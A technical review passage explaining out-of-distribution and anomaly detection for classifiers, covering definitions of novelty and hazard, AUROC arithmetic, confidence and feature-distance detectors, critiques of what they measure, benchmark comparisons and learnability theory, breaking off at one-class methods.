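# Anomalous, novel and unsafe inputs in machine learning: what out-of-distribution detectors detect

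## What anomalous, novel and unsafe mean

Anomaly detection is the part of statistics and machine learning that looks for observations that do not fit with the rest. Its first formal definitions date from the nineteenth century, when statisticians wrote of "discordant observations", as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. Its methods are now used to monitor card payments, computer networks and production lines. Out-of-distribution detection is a younger branch. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017 and trace the field to the observation that neural networks often give confident answers about kinds of things that were absent from their training.

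Papers in both fields usually give safety as the reason for the work. Yang and colleagues open with a driving system that should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters a scene unlike any in its training. Such examples rely on three inferences, each of which can fail: that a scene that looks odd is new, that the model will misread a new scene, and that the misreading will lead the car to do harm.

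### A classifier, a score and a threshold

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it one label from a fixed list. Engineers train a neural network to do this by feeding it many inputs with known labels and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match those labels. A hypothetical self-driving car has a classifier that gives each patch of the camera image one of five labels: car, truck, pedestrian, cyclist, or background, which covers empty road, sky and scenery. A separate program, the planner, uses the labels to decide when to steer and brake. The training images all come from dry days in one city.

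Statisticians treat such images as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which makes some images likely and others nearly impossible. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. Nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs of a city, so researchers decide by convention which images are ID and which are OOD. They count held-out test images from the same collection as ID, and they take OOD images from another collection or make them by altering the originals, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) describe in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*.

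A detector gives each input a numerical score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to describe detectors built on trained classifiers, which differ in how they compute the score. Suppose a detector on the invented car gives higher scores to stranger inputs, and its makers want it to find things outside the classifier's list of labels.

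| What the camera shows | Score | Outside the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.9 | yes |
| Boat on a trailer | 0.7 | yes |
| Car | 0.6 | no |
| Sofa | 0.4 | yes |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | no |
| Cyclist | 0.1 | no |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector raises an alarm for the deer, the boat and the car. The true positive rate, the share of targets that raise an alarm, is 2 out of 3 because the detector misses the sofa. The false positive rate, the share of non-targets that raise an alarm, is 1 out of 3 because of the car. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also catches the sofa without changing the false positive rate. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm for the car but misses the sofa. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

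The area under that curve, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random target scores higher than a random non-target, with a tie counted as half. Three targets and three non-targets make nine pairs. The deer and the boat each score higher than all three non-targets, and the sofa scores higher than the pedestrian and the cyclist but not the car. The target therefore scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

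Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as the positives. This leaves the AUROC unchanged if one also reverses the direction of the scores, but it changes the commonly reported "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" to mean the share of strange inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. The AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the targets are. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, preferred a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, because the AUROC looks too good when anomalies are scarce.

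More basically, the 0.89 depends on the right-hand column, which someone had to fill in before anyone could compute the number.

### Anomaly, outlier, novelty

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. To make this exact, they let p(x) be the probability density of normal data at the point x. A point is an anomaly if p(x) is at or below a threshold τ, chosen so that normal data rarely have a density that low.

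Ruff and colleagues illustrate the finer distinctions with cats. If normal means "cat", a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense because it comes from a different source. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier: improbable, but still a cat. A newly bred variety is a novelty, a sign that the distribution of normal data has changed. They then call all three anomalies because, they argue, the methods for finding them are essentially the same. That is reasonable for choosing an algorithm but less helpful for deciding how to respond to an alarm, since the LaPerm requires no change and the new breed requires retraining.

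Yang and colleagues sort the field by task instead. Most of their tasks can be told with handwritten digits:

- Anomaly detection starts from a clear definition of normal and flags departures from it, whether in surface appearance or in meaning. Factory inspection for defects is the usual application.
- Novelty detection flags classes absent from training. A detector might train on six of the ten digits and have to flag the other four, without telling the six apart.
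- Open-set recognition adds that last duty: the system must flag the four unknown digits and also name the six known ones correctly.
- OOD detection, in its mainstream form, has the same goal as open-set recognition. The difference is largely one of custom, since its researchers tend to take one whole dataset as ID and other datasets as OOD, for instance small photographs of animals and vehicles against photographs of house numbers.
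- Outlier detection has no separate training stage. The method receives the whole pile at once, mostly one digit with a few strays, and has to pick out the strays.

"Anomalous" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) are not synonyms, although many papers use them interchangeably. Li and colleagues point out that an anomaly may come from a sparsely populated region of the training distribution, without any distribution shift. An input can also be OOD without looking anomalous. For example, a photograph of a plain grey hatchback from a city outside the training set is OOD by origin, but nothing in the picture would show that.

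Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that there is no generally agreed, precise definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by brightening the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network that labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly got 80.4% right at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. These figures don't show at what brightness the images became OOD. Guérin and colleagues note that if the line is drawn where accuracy falls below a chosen level, being OOD becomes a property of a set of images and one network rather than of a single image.

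Whether an input is out of distribution (OOD) also depends on the reference. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish between what a model has learned and the operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend the system to work. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside it, but the model may not have learned to handle that sign. Both signs can be called OOD, but relative to different references, so a claim that a detector finds OOD inputs means little unless its author names the reference.

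### A new look and a new meaning

Much of the confusion comes from two kinds of change. One is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images, where the correct label for a tree is still "tree". Hodge and colleagues add other causes, including blurred cameras, loosened sensor mountings, and training data that under-represent conditions too dangerous or too expensive to record.

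An input shows class novelty, which many papers call semantic shift, when its true class is not in the training data. Li and colleagues give the example of an airplane shown to a model trained only to classify cats and dogs. That model has no correct answer available, whereas under covariate shift a correct answer exists and a good model may well produce it.

An image is visually novel if it looks unlike the training images. Visual novelty is related to covariate shift, but a shift is a change in a whole population of images and can occur without any single image being novel. If a city has twice as many foggy mornings this year, the distribution has shifted even though each foggy picture resembles foggy pictures already in the training set.

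Ahmed and Courville think the two kinds of change call for opposite responses. A model should be robust to differences in cameras and image compression, but it should raise an alarm when the identity of the object is new. Yang and colleagues mostly agree, and describe detecting covariate shift as controversial because it conflicts with the effort to make models cope with such shifts. They allow exceptions in fields such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want a model to answer only on scans that closely match its training data and to decline all others, even those it might have read correctly.

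The term "semantic anomaly" has two senses. For Ruff and colleagues, and in the benchmarks of Ahmed and Courville, it mainly means a new class, such as a dog among cats. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, use it in robotics for a misleading arrangement of familiar things, such as a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard. Such a scene contains no new class to detect. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) keeps the robotics sense but changes it slightly, describing semantic anomalies as failures in high-level reasoning, so that the term refers to the robot's mistake about the scene rather than the scene itself.

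"Contextual anomaly" is a clearer name for the misleading arrangement, in which familiar objects appear in an unusual relation that changes what they mean for the task. Semantic novelty then covers both class novelty and contextual anomaly. Statisticians have long used "contextual" more broadly, for any value that is odd only in its setting. Ruff and colleagues give the examples of a one-dollar Apple share price, which was ordinary before 1997 but would have been very odd in 2021, and a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in the Antarctic but not in the Amazon.

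Whether an input is anomalous depends on the task. Ahmed and Courville describe a kitchen with a bed in the middle, which is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes. For a system that recognises objects, the bed is an ordinary example of its class, and a model that became less sure of it because of the cooker behind it would be showing a bias.

### Four questions

An engineer who wants to know whether an input is dangerous could be asking any of the following:

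- Does the input look unlike the training data?
- Does it mean something new?
- Will the model be wrong?
- Will the system's action cause harm?

The questions about looks and meaning compare an input with the training set. Answering them doesn't require a trained model, although the question about meaning does require a statement of the task. Guérin and colleagues observe that a test of OOD detection doesn't depend on the network being protected, because the correct answers are the same for every network.

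Whether an input causes an error depends on the model, and two networks trained on the same images will err on different inputs. Guérin and colleagues therefore call the inputs a network gets right its scope, and the rest out-of-model-scope. Failure detection tries to identify the out-of-model-scope inputs. Novelty is a poor guide to them, since a network may classify a brightened photograph correctly and misclassify an untouched one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even the training set often contains examples that the trained classifier gets wrong.

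Two 2026 papers on vision systems for landing aircraft use the term "out-of-model-scope" differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* keeps the meaning that Guérin and colleagues gave it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* applies it to inputs for which the model's internal representation lacks the features on which its output normally relies. A model could be right without those features or wrong with them, so the two definitions do not necessarily cover the same inputs.

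A classifier can cause harm only through a system that acts on its labels, such as a car. Hodge and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a sequence of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A wrong label enters near the beginning of this sequence, and its effect depends on what the planner does with it and on who is in the way. A hazard is therefore a condition that can lead to harm given what the system does next.

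Papers on runtime monitors, which watch a deployed model and can reject its output or trigger a response, commonly say that a monitor should catch "unsafe" inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* lists two current meanings of an unsafe sample: one that falls outside the training distribution, and one that the classifier gets wrong. Neither meaning refers to harm to people. Safety engineers, by contrast, start with hazards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), an international standard, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards, here those caused by shortfalls in the specification or performance of a vehicle's functions. The definition doesn't mention novelty, though novelty may well be one cause of such hazards.

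### Eight scenes on one road

In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) built a set of 610 images and labelled each one independently for anomaly and hazard. An anomaly breaks the expected relations in a scene, and a hazard is a source of potential physical harm under normal interaction. The set has 213 safe images, 113 that are only anomalous, 111 that are only hazardous and 173 that are both. Some images were hard to label because a displaced object could seem either harmless or risky, and the researchers dropped those they could not agree on.

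An input can be odd because it looks new, because its meaning is new, or both. Treating these as separate properties turns the four combinations into eight. For each combination, the table gives an example scene for the invented car and the classifier's label.

| New look? | New meaning? | Harm? | Scene | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | A car drives ahead on a dry day, and the planner keeps its distance. | car (right) |
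| no | no | yes | A pedestrian crosses in ordinary light. The planner gets no warning and does not brake. | background (wrong) |
| yes | no | no | Fresh snow covers the car ahead, and the planner keeps its distance. | car (right) |
| yes | no | yes | A cyclist rides through sleet at night, and the planner does not slow down. | background (wrong) |
| no | yes | no | A lifelike mannequin stands in a shop window. The planner ignores it because it is off the road. | pedestrian (wrong) |
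| no | yes | yes | A car comes the wrong way down the lane. The planner assumes that cars in its lane move with it. | car (right) |
| yes | yes | no | A boat on a trailer passes in the next lane, and the planner stays in its own. | truck (wrong) |
| yes | yes | yes | A sofa lies in the lane, and the planner drives on. | background (wrong) |

A novelty detector has no basis for flagging the missed pedestrian, because people cross that street on dry days throughout the training set. The classifier misses this one anyway. The boat, by contrast, looks strange and is not in the list of labels. The classifier mistakes it for a truck, but the error has no consequences while the boat stays in its lane.

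A classification error is also neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. The classifier mislabels the boat and the mannequin, but no harm results. It correctly labels the wrong-way car as a car, and the planner's assumption still causes a crash. In the ISO standard's terms, the missed pedestrian looks like a shortfall in performance and the wrong-way car like a shortfall in specification, since nobody specified what the planner should do about a car facing it in its own lane.

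Small changes to the setting can move a scene from one row to another. If the trailer breaks loose and rolls into the car's path, the boat looks the same and the classifier gives it the same label, but it is now a hazard. The car's reaction can also make a scene unsafe. A planner that brakes hard for anything unusual might stop on a motorway because of a harmless boat. In driving simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, misleading signs and traffic lights led the vehicle to stop in the middle of intersections and on the freeway.

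The detector's AUROC on the six scores from earlier depends on which inputs count as targets, even though the scores stay the same. Suppose that the pedestrian, the boat and the sofa are the ones in the table, that the deer steps out in front of the vehicle and the planner does not brake, and that the car and the cyclist are ordinary ones which the classifier labels correctly. When the targets were the inputs outside the list of labels, the AUROC was 0.89. If the targets are instead the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which are the pedestrian, the deer, the boat and the sofa, the detector ranks 6 of 8 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. If the targets are the inputs that lead to harm, which are the deer, the sofa and the pedestrian, it ranks 5 of 9 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.56, barely better than chance. At the threshold of 0.5, it flags one of the three harmful inputs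 and two of the three harmless ones.

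## Detectors that read a classifier's confidence and features

Most OOD detectors use an already trained classifier and compute a score from the values it produces while predicting a label. They don't require retraining the classifier or change its accuracy, and they need no OOD examples, which are hard to collect in advance.

An image classifier first uses many layers to turn an image into a list of numbers, often about a thousand, called features. A final layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest logit as the label. Some detectors use the logits, some use the features, and some use both.

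### Confidence scores

Take a classifier with three classes: airplane, cat and truck. The softmax function turns its logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

People usually treat p_k as the classifier's probability for class k. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities, and the detector raises an alarm when the MSP is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a simple baseline, and Li and colleagues still count it among the most competitive methods. By convention, a high value of this score and the following ones means "normal", the reverse of the scores for the deer and the sofa.

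Suppose the logits for one image are (8, 2, 0). Their exponentials are about 2981, 7.4 and 1, so the MSP is 2981 / 2989.4, or about 0.997. A second image with logits (4, −2, −4) has the same MSP, because each logit is exactly 4 lower and subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the softmax. The MSP therefore depends only on the gaps between logits.

The maximum logit, max_k z_k, keeps the information that the softmax discards. It is 8 for the first image and 4 for the second. The energy score also keeps it, but uses all the logits:

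E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Detectors treat low energy as normal, so they use −E as the score. The score is about 8.003 for the first image and 4.003 for the second. A threshold of 6 would flag the second image and pass the first, although both have the same MSP.

When one logit dominates, as here, −E is almost equal to the maximum logit. The two differ when several logits are high together. Logits of (4, 4, 4) give an MSP of 1/3, the lowest possible with three classes, but −E is about 5.10. The energy score therefore ranks this image as more normal than the one with logits (4, −2, −4), which the classifier labels with high confidence. The score measures the total strength of the response across the known classes, which is often high when confidence is high, but not always.

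### Distance scores

Feature-based detectors skip the final layer and compare the new image's features, written φ(x), with those of the training images. For the Mahalanobis distance, one first computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c. One then computes a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely training images scatter around their own class average in each direction. The score is the negative of the distance to the nearest class:

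d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

score(x) = −min_c d_c(x)

The inverse of Σ scales the distance by how much features normally vary in each direction. Suppose the features have variance 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another. An image displaced by 1 from the class average along the first direction has a squared distance of 1²/1 = 1. A second image, displaced by the same amount along the second direction, has a squared distance of 1²/0.01 = 100. The first image is one standard deviation from the average and the second is ten, so only the second looks unusual.

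This calculation amounts to modelling each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) points out that the calculation assumes the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and the clouds of all classes have the same shape.

Nearest-neighbour detection makes no assumption about shape. One common version divides every feature vector by its length, which gives u = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, and finds the k-th closest training vector, u₍k₎:

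score(x) = −‖u − u₍k₎‖

Two vectors u and v of length 1 at an angle θ satisfy ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by angle. With k = 1, a single stray training image would make everything close to it look normal, so practitioners choose a larger k. The method has to store features for the training images, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only the averages and one matrix.

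Several widely used methods build on these scores. ViM (virtual-logit matching) measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data, and uses that amount as the logit of an extra, made-up class. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before the final layer computes the logits, and is usually followed by the energy score.

Outlier exposure changes the training itself. Alongside the labelled images, the engineers supply a collection of outliers and train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes whenever it receives one. The quantity that training minimises is

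L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over training images + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), uniform) over outliers

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, f(x) the classifier's output, and α the weight of the second goal.

### The charge that these scores measure something else

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures what users want to know, which is whether an image comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that the classifier's output doesn't clearly favour one of the known labels, and a large feature distance means that the image has an atypical representation inside the network. Training a classifier only to separate known classes doesn't require it to learn the information needed to identify images from a different distribution.

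Their simplest demonstration uses a ResNet-18, a small standard network, trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of images from those classes correctly. When it was given images of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, presumably because what distinguishes cats from airplanes and trucks also distinguishes dogs from them. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from ID images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Confidence can fail in the same way. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

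A classifier with three classes needs to learn very little, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They built what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images to tell the two apart. Although no real detector has this advantage, the oracle could not cleanly separate ID images from the more difficult OOD ones in any of the four networks. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that relies on the features. That is probably too strong, because a linear oracle's boundary through the feature space is always flat. Distance-based detectors can have curved boundaries, and a more flexible oracle might find differences that theirs missed.

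They next examined features that do contain a usable difference. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions along which the ID and OOD features together vary most, and kept whichever number worked best for each OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions change with the OOD data. For one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the 32 directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar classes made detection worse on photographs of textures and of wild species.

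In the two-direction example above, suppose a new class differs from the training data by 3 along the direction with variance 1. Its squared distance is 9. An ordinary image from a slightly different camera moves by 0.5 along the direction with variance 0.01, so its squared distance is 25, and the detector ranks it as more unusual than the new class. Someone who knew what the new class looked like could ignore the second direction, but nobody knows that when building the detector.

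Confidence can be low on ID images and high on OOD images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that could each supply the label, and networks label these photographs with much less confidence than other ID images. Confidence scores separated these ambiguous photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped surfaces are not an ImageNet class, but images of them often got very confident labels, and all the confidence scores that Li and colleagues tried detected them about as well as chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images with the MSP, and more than 60% with the maximum logit or the energy score.

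They found a similar pattern in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither let through at least 95% of the sentence pairs from a second dataset, which consists of image captions. This is weaker evidence for their argument than the dog example, because the second dataset uses the same three labels. The change is therefore a covariate shift, and the confident answers may well have been correct.

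### Ensembles, outliers and scale

Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies, including adding a confidence score to a distance score so that each might catch what the other misses. Summing the MSP and the Mahalanobis score helped some networks detect textures but brought no clear advantage on the other OOD datasets. When a network gives ID and OOD images the same features, it also gives them the same logits, so no combination of the two scores can tell the images apart.

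A more ambitious remedy is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of a network with different random starting points, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliar input. In Bayesian terms, the uncertainty of the combined prediction has two parts. One is ambiguity in the data, which more training examples cannot remove. The other is epistemic uncertainty, or doubt about which network is correct given limited data. The ensemble's disagreement estimates this second part.

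Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited ID data, the correct parameters would be known and the uncertainty would vanish, even though OOD inputs would still exist. Their experiment used a Bayesian final layer on the fixed features of a ResNet-18, not an ensemble. They trained the layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

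It is less clear how far this applies to real ensembles. Enough data will determine the parameters of a simple model such as a single layer on fixed features. Whole networks can agree on every training image and still differ on other images, so the members of an ensemble might still disagree about dogs. But their training doesn't ensure that they will, and if they all rely on features that cats and dogs share, they will all misclassify dogs with high confidence.

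Outlier exposure improved detection in most of the tests with new classes. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with outliers from a collection of everyday photographs, got better at flagging images from most other datasets, though not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar classes with changed appearance, such as blurred, noisy or differently sourced images, and it also fell on ordinary test images. Training a model to be unsure about a broad range of images seems to make it unsure about unusual pictures of things it could otherwise recognise.

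Another remedy is to give the classifier an "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The approach works when engineers can guess roughly what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

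Larger networks with more training data did better, which fits the argument, since a model that has to tell more things apart learns more features. But progress was slow, and the largest model in the comparison, pretrained on images from across the internet, still had more than 5% error from overlapping features on ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes outside the ImageNet list. Some of the apparent gains from scale arose because a few networks had already been trained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes the supposedly new classes. Their detection scores jumped, while their ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

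### What the scores still achieve

These scores separate many OOD inputs from ID inputs, even if they measure something other than what their users want. Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 public ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets. The table gives the average share of OOD images that each detector accepted at a threshold accepting 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

| Detector | OOD images let through |
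|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| MSP | 52.7% |
| Energy with ReAct | 51.0% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

A detector with random scores would let through 95% of the unfamiliar images, and every method in the table does far better. Catching half of them with few false alarms is useful for many purposes, but it is far from guaranteeing that an unfamiliar image will be caught.

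The last row is Müller and Hein's method. They had noticed that the Mahalanobis distance worked very well for some networks and badly for others that were just as accurate. In the bad cases, the lengths of the feature vectors varied much more than a Gaussian model allows, both within classes and between them. The score then depended mostly on length, so images with longer feature vectors looked more anomalous, whether they were ID or OOD. Plain black or single-colour images, which any detector ought to flag, passed as normal because they produce little activity in the network and therefore short feature vectors.

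The proposed remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the class averages, the covariance matrix and the distance. This improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance for 41 of the 44 networks. For SwinV2-B, it cut the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a dataset whose makers had removed images containing ID objects. Another network failed 14 of 17 tests with synthetic images such as noise before the change and none after it.

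These gains don't refute Li and colleagues. Dividing by length uses only ID data and removes a distortion in how the detector measures distance, but it cannot separate dogs from cats if the network has not learned a difference between them.

The two papers differ on one point. Müller and Hein attribute their gains to a better fit between the Gaussian model and the ID features. Li and colleagues fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance to the features of a ResNet-50, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the covariance matrix, step by step, with one that treats all directions alike. Detection of new classes improved at every step. A standard ResNet-50 is also one of the three networks for which Müller and Hein's method did slightly worse than the original, at 52.0% against 49.5%. A better description of normal data therefore helps with many networks, but it does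 not improve detection in general.

### The same detector on differently trained networks

Averages over many networks hide how much a detector's performance depends on the network. In Müller and Hein's results, the energy score let through 40.1% of OOD images for a ConvNeXt-B network that had first trained on the larger version of ImageNet. For the same architecture trained only on standard ImageNet, it let through 90.9%, hardly better than random scores. The share that the MSP let through rose from 41.7% to 61.4%.

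Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated this dependence by comparing 56 versions of ResNet-50 that had the same architecture and training data (ImageNet) but different training recipes. Some recipes distorted or blended the training images, some added deliberately misleading perturbations (adversarial training), and others trained for longer or with newer settings. They ran 21 detectors on every version, including the MSP, the maximum logit, the energy score, the plain Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance, ViM and ReAct. The eight OOD test datasets ranged from closely related classes to handwritten digits and synthetic noise.

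The results only partly support the common assumption that a more accurate classifier also makes a better detector. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of the networks in this range had gone through adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Above 76.19%, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. That is too weak to show that higher accuracy generally worsens detection, but it does mean that the extra accuracy did not improve detection on average.

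Some detectors declined steeply. ReAct and SCALE, a related method that rescales features, performed best or nearly best with the original training recipe but worse with modern ones. Krumpl and colleagues think that such methods are tuned, perhaps unintentionally, to the network they were developed on. For instance, ReAct caps large feature values, and recipes that blend training images or soften their labels compress the features and change which values are large. Nearest-neighbour distance and GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers of the network, were steadier. SCALE still had the best average rank of all 21 detectors, so an engineer who chooses it gets better peak performance but less consistency.

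In a statistical breakdown of the AUROC values, the type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation. The particular pairing of network and detector explained 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. Without the closely related classes, which were hard for every detector, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

A published ranking of detectors on one network is therefore weak evidence of their ranking on another. Krumpl and colleagues advise testing a detector on the network it will be used with, and preferring detectors that use distances or feature statistics when the training recipe is unusual. They studied only one architecture in depth, with a preliminary check on vision transformers. They also tuned the adjustable detectors on a validation set that included some OOD images, which would not be available for truly unknown inputs.

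### What has to be true of the unknown data

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single algorithm can work for all kinds of unknowns, even if existing detectors each work for only some. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to cover the AUROC as well as the error rate.

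In this setting, an algorithm is trained only on labelled samples from an ID distribution. The test data mix ID data with data from new classes, in unknown proportions. OOD detection is learnable over a collection of such situations if, as the training set grows, a single algorithm's error in each situation approaches the lowest that its available rules can achieve there. Ordinary classification is learnable in this sense without any assumption about the distribution, provided the family of rules is not too rich.

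Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed at OOD detection across all possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. The main obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. For example, a blurred image of a distant animal may show a cat, which is one of the classifier's labels, or a dog, which is not. A detector can avoid mistakes on the cats by accepting all such images, or on the dogs by rejecting them all, but it can't do both. The best compromise depends on how common dogs are and how often they look like this, and the training data contain no information about either.

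Fang and colleagues show that detection can be impossible even when no image could have come from both distributions. This can happen when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different ways the rules can divide up a set of points. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is what makes learning possible. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, when the distributions don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition because each pixel has finitely many values, but there are so many possible images that the theorem gives little assurance that a training set of realistic size is large enough.

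They also give a more hopeful result for the common case where the developer has only a limited number of ID datasets in mind. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible error on the ID data and also on every OOD distribution that might turn up. They expect this condition to hold for images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

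Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered this picture too pessimistic because detectors often work in practice, so they relaxed the definition of learnability. Under the usual definition, which they call uniform, a number of training samples fixed in advance must be enough to reach a given error on any distribution. Under the non-uniform definition, the algorithm must still stop and succeed with high probability, but the number of samples it needs may depend on the distribution. The table gives their results for ID and OOD data that do not overlap.

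| Further assumption | Learnable non-uniformly? | Learnable uniformly? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A gap of more than a known distance τ between ID and OOD data | yes | yes, if the ID data lie in a region of known, limited size |
| A density, for either the ID or the OOD data, that changes only gradually, with known limits | yes | yes, if the ID data lie in a region of known, limited size |
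| A convex ID region (one without dents or holes), in two or more dimensions | no | no |
| A convex ID region and ID data that have a density | yes | no, even in a region of limited size |

The first row is stronger than the earlier result because it holds even when the algorithm may use any rule. A finite sample always leaves spaces between its points, and without further assumptions the OOD data could lie in any of them. If the detector accepts the spaces, it may accept all the OOD data, and if it rejects them, it rejects most new ID data. Garov and Chaudhuri show that every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some situation, where α is the share of OOD inputs. This is 25% when OOD and ID inputs are equally common. They also disprove a conjecture in Fang and colleagues' 2022 paper that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever a perfect rule exists. Their counterexample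 is the family of rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, which has a VC dimension of 1 but can't be learned from samples of ID data because they don't reveal which number to leave out.

If all OOD data are known to be farther than τ from all ID data, a simple detector can exploit this gap by accepting an input exactly when it lies within τ of a training point. It never accepts an OOD input, and it accepts more of the ID region as the training set grows. This is essentially nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1 and a threshold of τ.

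Gradually changing densities help for a related reason. If the ID density must fall gradually to zero before the OOD region begins, little of the ID data can lie near the border, so a detector that rejects the border area wrongly rejects few ID inputs. Convexity alone is not enough, because nearly all the ID data could lie on the edge of the region, such as the circumference of a circle. A polygon made by joining any finite number of points on a circle touches the circle only at its corners, so almost every new point from the circumference falls outside the polygon.

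Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed on benchmarks because real data and the benchmarks happen to have convenient properties like these. That is plausible, but someone who has only ID data cannot check it, because τ describes the distance to inputs that nobody has collected yet.

The gap also has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of dogs and cats may be well separated as images, but Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 gave them overlapping features. A ball around the features of a cat then also contains the features of dogs, and adding more cats to the training set only adds more such balls.

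## Detectors that model what normal data look like

Another family of detectors needs no class labels. These detectors learn from a collection of normal examples and score a new input by how poorly it fits them. They suit a factory that has thousands of sound recordings of working machines and hardly any of broken ones.

### One-class boundaries

A one-class method encloses the normal data in a boundary and treats whatever lies outside as anomalous. Support vector data description (SVDD) uses a ball. Given n unlabelled training examples with features φ(x_i), it chooses the centre c and radius R that minimise

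R² + (1/(νn)) Σ_i max(0, ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² − R²)

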